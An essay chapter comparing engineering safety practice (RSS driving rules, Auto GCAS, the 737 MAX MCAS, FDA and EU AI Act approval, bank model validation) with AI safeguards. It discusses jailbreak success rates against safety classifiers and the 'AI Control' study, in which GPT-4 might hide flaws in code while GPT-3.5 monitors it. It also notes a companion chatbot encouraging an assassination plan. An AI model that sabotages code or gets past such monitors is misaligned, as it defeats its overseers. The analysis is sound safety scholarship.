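On a road, the set of recoverable states depends on what other drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, dealt with this by turning the legal duty of care into formulas. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They called the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The minimum distance to the car in front is

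d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes only at b_min.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

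- While it responds, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) ≈ 55.1 m to stop.
- The front car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.
- The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m.

At 20 m/s the rear car covers 40 metres in two seconds, about the gap that driving instructors recommend. If the gap gets shorter, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The rule works like Simplex, with the distance as the boundary and braking as the fallback.

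Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys the rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm that no such collisions occur. Other drivers can still hit a car that obeys the rule. No rule could prevent this on a motorway with cars on every side, so the model is designed only to ensure that the car does not cause an accident.

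The choice of b_max is partly a social decision. The gap has to be 45 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and 65 metres if it might stop dead. With 65-metre gaps, traffic would no longer flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as b_max.

The proof also assumes that the car perceives speeds and distance correctly. Suppose the car in front is doing 15 m/s and the sensors report 20. The correct minimum distance is then about 51 metres, so a car that keeps 40 metres away is about 11 metres too close, but the monitor detects no violation. If the sensors miss the car in front, the monitor never applies the formula to it. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian before the collision.

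Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, and want at least two independent systems to be able to detect every object. If each misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both should miss only one in 100 million. But heavy fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at once. False detections are dangerous too. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce misleading radar reflections, and an emergency stop for a manhole cover can cause a crash. The distance check is still simple, but much of its input now comes from learned models that nobody can fully verify.

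### Aircraft that pull themselves up

The best evidence that a monitor can save lives comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots who lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). In late 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up immediately, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

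Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

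Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many, in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count on Lockheed Martin's page may be out of date, because the page still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as plans, and the company sells the system. But the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It is also hard to see how an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have survived without the system.

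The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere with the pilot, and only their third that it prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and then it would save nobody. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their timing, the designers worked out that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to pull up in time, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

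Other systems should accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer hazards. Lift doors, for example, should reopen whenever somebody might be in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by a few seconds, while a missed person could be injured.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic protection became a hazard. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when this angle became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

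On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that Indonesian investigators later found was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

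MCAS did what its designers had specified. Its check was simple, but with a single sensor it could not tell a dangerous angle from a broken sensor. Its response was also dangerous when the alarm was false. The requirements for Auto GCAS, which Hobbs and colleagues summarise, cover both problems:

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Does not act if a system it relies on has failed | Acted on one sensor without comparing it with the other |
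| End of the manoeuvre | Stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground | Could start again after each correction by the pilots |
| The pilots' knowledge | Training, and a signal on the display | Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual |

Boeing changed the software before US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the two sensors and switches itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. Switching off is acceptable here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A protection that has to keep working needs a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

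### Harm that no sensor measures

The assumption that a simple check can recognise danger therefore holds fairly well for machines, provided that the sensors are reliable. Sensors can measure altitude and distance, and engineers can use the laws of motion to calculate which states are recoverable. Nobody can measure the harmfulness of text this way, because whether a paragraph about a virus is dangerous depends on what it explains, what the reader already knows and what the reader intends to do.

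The fallback, however, is easier to provide for a chatbot than for an aircraft. A fixed message declining to answer needs no verification and rarely hurts anyone, though it can harm someone who urgently needs medical information.

Developers therefore rely on classifiers, learned models that score text so that software can block anything scoring above a threshold. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer, often while the main model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic trained on examples another model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

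Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past its model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. An earlier version was harder to get past but refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

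A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of real traffic. It runs a small check on every exchange and a larger one only on those that look suspicious, which takes one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger one every time. Part of the reduction comes from reading the main model's internal activity, which has already been computed. This also makes the monitor less independent of the system it monitors, and independence was the first of Sha's conditions.

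The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives a comparable figure. Testers had flagged 309 unsafe conversations about biological threats, and OpenAI's monitor blocked 305 of them (98.7%) in a simulation. OpenAI noted that the simulation did not include people who change their approach after being blocked.

When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can stop more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 95% of those. In a million conversations, it stops 95 dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it also stops about 3,800 harmless ones, or 40 for each dangerous one. At 0.05%, it stops about 500, or five for each. Pilots would not accept such a ratio, but a false alarm does much less harm to a chatbot user than to a pilot.

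The missed cases are more serious. Under IEC 61508, a safety function that fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed meets only SIL 1, the lowest level. Anthropic's 4.4% and OpenAI's 1.3% would both fall in this range. The comparison is generous, because SIL figures cover only random failures, not those caused by people looking for weaknesses. Both companies' figures also cover only a few well-defined subjects, and a classifier trained on weapons is little use for detecting a chatbot's bad financial advice.

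Code is hard to judge for similar reasons. A change that sends customer records to another server may be a backup or a theft. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), in *AI Control*, tested a design that closely resembles Simplex. A capable model, GPT-4, wrote programs and might have hidden a flaw in them. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, scored how suspicious each program looked. In one version of the design it also rewrote the most suspicious programs, so it served as both monitor and fallback. The researchers called GPT-3.5 "trusted" because they considered it unlikely to sabotage the work. Sha's design requires the fallback to be verified, but nobody had verified GPT-3.5, and it could overlook a flaw that it was not capable enough to understand.

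Sha's original approach still works for AI wherever an answer is easier to check than to produce. A small proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof regardless of which model wrote it, just as one pass through a list can confirm that it is sorted. Such a checker can also confirm that software meets its specification, but someone first has to write a specification that rules out the harm.

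## Approval for a stated use

A specification is much easier to write for a system with one job, so engineers and regulators often narrow the job. The maker states what the system is for and where it may work, shows that it is safe for that use, and either forbids other uses or seeks new approval for them. For example, a plate in a lift that reads "8 persons, 630 kg" sets the maximum load, so nobody has to show that the lift is safe with 20 people.

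Approval for a stated use depends on the fourth assumption of the tool-reliability framing, that the developer knows the system's purpose in advance. The assumption was reasonable for cars and medical software. EU lawmakers then made it the basis of a general law on AI, just as models without a fixed purpose were coming into use.

### Where a car may drive itself

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It defines a system's operating domain (in full, the "operational design domain") as the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. The higher levels differ mainly in what happens at the edge of the domain:

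| Level | Who drives inside the domain | At the edge of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches | The driver has to notice and take over |
| 3 | The system | The system asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | The system | The system can bring the car to a safe state without help |
| 5 | The system | There is no edge, because the system works wherever a person could drive |

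German authorities approved a Level 3 system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021. At first it worked only on suitable stretches of German motorway and at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz therefore did not have to show that the car could handle cyclists or oncoming traffic. Three years later the authorities raised the limit to 95 km/h. A car needs about two and a half times as much distance to brake from 95 km/h as from 60 km/h, so evidence from traffic jams would not have been enough.

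A stated domain protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use the automatic steering of its Level 2 system, Autopilot, only on limited-access highways. In May 2016 a driver in Florida used it on a road that other traffic could cross, and died when his car hit a lorry turning across its path. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's design let drivers use it on unsuitable roads, and recommended that carmakers build the restriction into the car. A warning in a manual is only a soft limit, like Jason Lemkin's instruction to his coding agent. The car could enforce a hard limit by checking its position on a map and preventing drivers from switching the system on where it isn't meant to be used.

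### Hazards without a fault

No part of that Tesla had malfunctioned. Its designers had not built the system to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Functional safety deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover such a case. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way.

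The standard divides driving situations into four groups. The examples here are illustrations:

| | The developer knows about it | The developer does not know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A dry motorway in daylight | An odd-looking lorry that the car happens to recognise |
| Hazardous | Low sun that blinds the camera | A situation that nobody has thought of |

Developers use analysis, simulation and test drives to find unknown hazards. They can then make a known hazard safe by improving the design, for instance by adding a second type of sensor, or by restricting the operating domain, for instance by not running the system when the sun is low. They can never be sure they have found every hazard, so they also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

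ISO 21448 drops the assumption that harm comes from malfunction. It still requires a stated purpose, because without an operating domain the list of situations to consider would be endless.

### Locked algorithms and planned changes

Medical software that works at one hospital can fail at another. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) mentions a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore reviews a medical device for a particular use, which specifies the patients and the medical condition.

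The first AI devices the FDA approved typically contained "locked" algorithms. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines these as algorithms that give the same result each time for the same input and do not change with use. Locking ensures that patients get the software the FDA reviewed. But the software cannot improve with use, and a manufacturer that retrains it will often need a new review.

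The discussion paper proposed that manufacturers agree on changes with the FDA in advance. A manufacturer would submit a plan with its first application, setting out what it expected to change and how it would test each change. It could then release any update that stayed within the plan without another review. Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), two years later. The guidance adds a third part to the plan, an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

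One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the new version may miss slightly more real episodes than the original, but only within a fixed margin.

Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 episodes, the new version detects 895, or 89.5%. This looks close enough, but the true rate could be lower than the measured one. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

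0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.879

This is just under the required 88%, so the manufacturer cannot release the update. The same detection rate in a test on 2,000 episodes would give 88.4%, and the update would pass. The manufacturer always compares an update with the original device. If it compared each version with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points and leave the alarm at 80%.

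The guidance also gives examples of changes that fall outside a plan:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms | Warning before the patient becomes unstable |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more types of X-ray machine | Finding collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

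In the 2019 version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm to detect more episodes. This fails, but the manufacturer discovers that the new model can unexpectedly predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The FDA would still want a new review before the manufacturer could advertise this ability, because the agreed tests cannot measure how well the alarm predicts instability. Requiring a new review works when unexpected abilities are rare and a manufacturer can report them.

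The FDA became stricter between the two documents. In 2019, its feeding-tube example let the manufacturer plan for the software to alert nurses directly once it was accurate enough. The 2024 version leaves this out. The FDA now says that planned changes must keep a device within its intended use and generally must not change which patients and conditions it is for. Significant changes outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell. The examples explain the agency's reasoning well, but they are not evidence that change plans have made patients safer.

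### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that the Act took the idea of an intended purpose from EU product law, and gives the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer has to meet one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Purpose also matters in consumer law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted to enter, although the difference would not have mattered to most buyers.

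The proposal defined a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intended, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Whether a system was high-risk depended on this description. High-risk purposes included sorting job applications, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and examining asylum claims. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, achieve suitable accuracy and make human oversight possible, which under Article 14 included providing a stop button.

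The stated purpose also limited how much testing a provider had to do. For a program that sorts job applications, it might be enough to check that the program does not discriminate against protected groups. US bank regulators had likewise told banks in 2011 to validate their models for the intended use. Testing only for the stated purpose is a sensible way to avoid pointless tests, as long as that purpose covers what people actually do with the system.

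OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick argue that the proposal was therefore out of date from the start. The duties were written for a provider that first chooses a purpose and then builds the system, for instance by collecting data that represent the people on whom it will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot work in this order. To comply, it would have to prepare for recruitment, border control and every other use on the list, in every population, before knowing whether anyone wanted those uses.

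People can also use a model for a listed purpose that it wasn't built for. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The proposal classified estimating this risk as a high-risk purpose.

Boine and Rolnick thought the organisations using a model would struggle just as much. Many would be schools, courts and local authorities, which have no access to the training data and little money to adapt a model. They might ignore the law, avoid high-risk uses, or do work that few could afford. The argument is stronger for the duties on data than for those on accuracy. An employer without access to the training data cannot check whether it represented the employer's applicants, but can still test how the model ranks 1,000 old job applications.

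### Who should carry the duties

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, changed its position on general-purpose systems several times. Boine and Rolnick trace the drafts up to the European Parliament's version:

| Draft | Treatment of general-purpose systems |
|---|---|
| Council, November 2021 | They have no intended purpose, so they carry no duties. Whoever puts one to a high-risk use becomes its provider. |
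| Council, May 2022 | If a system may serve a high-risk use, its provider has most of the high-risk duties, unless the instructions exclude all such uses. |
| Council, November 2022 | Providers have some high-risk duties, but only after a further legal act has adapted them to general-purpose systems. |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Developers of foundation models, which they train on broad data for many tasks, have duties of their own, whatever the use. |

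The exception in the May 2022 draft would have let a developer avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, while Parliament could still respond.

Industry groups wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. In September 2022 the software trade association BSA and nine other groups urged lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out of the EU AI Act. BSA (2022) argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, and harm open-source development and the adoption of AI in Europe. BSA also thought each duty should go to the company best placed to meet it, according to Morrison's *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (2022). About 15 associations made a similar appeal a year later, according to Agence Europe's *Around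 fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

There is a good case for applying recruitment rules to the employer that uses a model rather than to the model's developer. The same model can translate menus and rank job applicants, and only the employer knows it is using the model to rank applicants. The employer also has applications to test the model on, and decides whether a person reads them before it rejects anyone. If the developer had to meet the rules, it would pay for tests that most of its customers don't need, and it would still know nothing about a particular employer's applicants. A volunteer who publishes a model for free could not afford the tests.

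But the developer is best placed to meet some duties. It chooses the training data and can retrain the model, and one flaw in a widely used model affects thousands of products. Some harms also involve no high-risk use. Boine and Rolnick cite Replika, a companion chatbot that produced encouraging replies to a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. Companionship was not on the high-risk list. They also cite a drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons after researchers reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules. That model had a clear and beneficial purpose, so a stated purpose can fail to protect people even when the tool is narrow.

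Boine and Rolnick agreed with industry that a developer could not meet the high-risk duties for every possible use, but they concluded that developers needed different rules rather than the exemption industry favored. They still faulted Parliament's version for requiring an appropriate level of predictability, which they thought nobody could achieve, and for relying on companies to assess their own risks, since a company that reported fewer risks might get to market sooner.

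General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so the definition does not need to name a purpose.

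All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The operation count is easy to check but doesn't measure what the model can do. A more efficient method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold, so the Commission can also add models to the group.

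### The rules in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties and powers apply regardless of the purpose the developer states.

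A stated purpose still matters for the products built on a model. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their duties. This practice resembles the exception in the Council's draft of May 2022. The European Commission tried to limit it in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough under the draft, and the provider has to describe the intended use across its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Another law firm, ADVANT Nctm, explains that the classification depends partly on how the provider presents the system on the market.

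Suppose a company sells an assistant for "all your office work" and its website shows a manager using it to rank job applicants, while the terms of service forbid recruitment. Under the draft, the assistant would probably count as high-risk. If the company sold it only for writing e-mails and consistently excluded recruitment, an employer who used it to rank applicants would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. This rule, now in Article 25 of the Act, goes back to the Council's draft of November 2021.

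An original provider that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one is also exempt from the usual duty to help the new provider with information and technical access. The employer would then have all the duties but less of the information it needs to meet them, the problem Boine and Rolnick described. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm PLMJ points out, though the authorities are likely to follow them. Their effect is still hard to judge, because the EU has postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or later.

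The FDA regulates products and has no separate rules for general-purpose models. US law defines a medical device partly by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose or treat a disease. A company that sells a general chatbot without medical claims can therefore argue that the chatbot is not a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

The FDA may treat a medical device built on a language model as a new type of device. Most devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to one already on sale. FDA official Jessica Paulsen said in a November 2024 presentation that generative AI can raise new questions of safety, so a product may need the "De Novo" route for new types of device. The FDA may then set special conditions, such as a plan for monitoring performance after release (Paulsen, 2024, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*).

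Language models also usually fall outside the FDA's 2019 definition of a locked algorithm, because they choose each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently even if nobody changes the model. The manufacturer has to show that the whole range of likely answers is acceptable. If it rents the model from another company, it also needs a contract that fixes the version, or the model could change without going through the agreed tests.

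### The model and the product

The assumption that the developer knows the purpose in advance has failed for general-purpose models, and the AI Act no longer relies on it there. The assumption can still hold for a product. For example, a hospital that buys an assistant to draft discharge letters knows what the assistant is for and can test it on past letters from its own wards.

Keeping people within that purpose is difficult because the underlying model can do much more. A doctor might ask the letter-writing assistant for a drug dose, which nobody has tested it on. A car can use a map to check whether it is on a motorway, but software has to infer the purpose of a question from its wording. A question about a mole could come from a medical student or a worried patient. Designers can avoid this problem by removing the text box. If the software sends the model a radiologist's report and accepts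 only one of five urgency codes in return, users cannot give the model another job. Such products are close to the narrow systems that regulators designed approval for. Companies also sell agents for any task on a computer, and the usefulness of these agents depends on having no such boundary.

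## Testing before release

A product with a narrow, stated purpose can still do its job badly. Validation means checking, before and during use, that a system performs its intended task well enough. It depends on the fifth assumption of the tool-reliability framing, that a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

US banks had unusually detailed official advice on validation. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The OCC had already advised its examiners on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000, so the guidance did not come from the AI debate.

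### A credit-scoring model under SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is a typical example. Suppose a bank builds one for personal loans with only two inputs. The first, *m*, is the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past year, and the second, *d*, is the share of income that goes on existing debts:

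p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.8m + 2d

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant will default within two years. Someone who has missed no payments and spends 20% of their income on debts has a p of about 7%. One missed payment would double this to 14%. The bank lends only if p is below 10%.

The bank's validators first check the formula's *conceptual soundness*, or whether its design makes sense. Missed payments and heavy debts are plausible reasons for a default, so the inputs are easy to defend, but the data may not be. A formula developed from records of loans to homeowners may not work for students. The records also leave out everyone the bank turned down, because it never learned whether they would have repaid.

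The validators then change the inputs slightly. Raising *d* from 20% to 21% moves the estimate from 6.9% to 7.0%, which is reassuring. If the estimate jumped to 15%, that would suggest an unstable model. They also try extreme values, such as an applicant whose debt payments exceed their income, to find where the formula stops being usable.

*Outcomes analysis* compares the estimates with what borrowers did. One form of it is back-testing, in which validators use loans from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose they check 10,000 loans:

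| Estimated risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 4,000 | 200 | 300 |
| About 7% | 4,000 | 280 | 420 |
| About 9% | 2,000 | 180 | 270 |

The model puts the three groups in the right order, but each has 50% more defaults than it predicted. If the predictions were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the total would fall between about 610 and 710 in 95% of such tests, and here it is 990. A bank that uses the model only to pick its safest applicants would still pick the right ones. But this bank also relies on the 10% limit, and two of the three groups had default rates above it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wanted banks to run several kinds of test because a model can rank risks well and still misjudge their size.

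The estimate covers two years, so a full back-test of new loans takes at least that long. In the meantime, the bank can watch for early signs of trouble, such as missed payments in the first few months. The agencies counted these early warnings as part of outcomes analysis.

*Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model keeps working as intended while the bank uses it. It includes comparing the model's scores with those of a credit bureau and studying overrides, cases where loan officers reverse the model's decision. If officers often approve people the model rejects, and those people repay, the model probably needs revising. Monitoring can also reveal that the customers have changed, for instance because the bank has started lending through a phone app. The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

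The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence, and influence within the bank. Developers have an incentive to approve their own model. The managers who use it are also less likely to question results that benefit them, such as an underestimate of defaults that lets them lend more. An independent expert may spot the problem but can do little without the authority to stop the bank from using the model.

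It is hard to tell how much harm this process prevented. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks' models had underestimated how many losses would occur together under extreme stress. The back-test above has the same weakness, because its range of 610 to 710 assumes that borrowers default independently, which is not true in a recession. Banks had had official advice on validation for eight years when the crisis came. The 2011 guidance extended that advice to how banks develop, use and govern their models, but better governance cannot provide data on a crisis that has not happened yet.

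### 275 million miles without a death

A bank with 10,000 loans sees hundreds of defaults, so it can soon tell whether its estimates are wrong. Fatal car crashes are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel on the road to show that they are safe. At the time, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven.

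If a car causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−λn). A developer who wants 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers needs a distance at which cars with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = −ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to show that their death rate is below the limit, assuming nobody died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the developer changes the software.

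Common failures are much easier to test for. There were about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. At the other extreme, a single safety function would have to run for more than 34,000 years without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone that it meets SIL 4.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous, a developer must test the chatbot on about 3 million questions like the ones people will ask and find no dangerous answers. If the chatbot gives a billion answers a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,000 dangerous ones.

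### Simulation and safety cases

Developers of self-driving cars responded by concentrating their tests on dangerous situations. These are rare in ordinary driving, but developers can repeat the same one thousands of times, with small variations, in a simulator or on a test track. By early 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

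In 2021 Waymo published a test based on 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. Its engineers reconstructed the crashes in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. These are the company's own results, and they depend on how realistically the simulated cars behave. A test based on crashes caused by people also leaves out mistakes that only software would make.

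Developers can combine such results in a safety case, as builders of aircraft and power plants do. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and in 2020 the standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard on safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For the safe following distance that Mobileye's researchers worked out, it might look like this:

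- *Claim:* on dry motorways, the car will not hit the vehicle in front.
- *Evidence:* a proof of the distance formula, and measurements of the sensors' errors.
- *Argument:* the proof rules out a collision if the sensors are accurate and the car in front brakes no harder than expected, and the measurements show that the sensors are accurate enough in dry weather.

A written safety case makes gaps easier to find. A critic can point out that nobody measured the sensors at dusk, or that the argument depends on how hard other cars brake. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft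 with a long service record was safe anyway, and no one effectively challenged them.

### What US bank regulators left out

On 17 April 2026 the US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but drops the yearly review and lets banks decide how often to validate. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

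In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and state that they are "not within the scope of this guidance". They add that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance therefore still covers the bank's credit-scoring formula and a conventional machine-learning model that does the same job, but not a language model that reads the application and recommends a decision.

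This is the clearest official acknowledgement that fifteen years of validation practice does not simply carry over to general-purpose models. The agencies gave only novelty and rapid change as their reasons, so they stopped short of saying that validation fails for these models. Language models were also an awkward fit for SR 11-7 from the start, because it covered only methods with quantitative output, while language models produce text, such as a letter to a customer.

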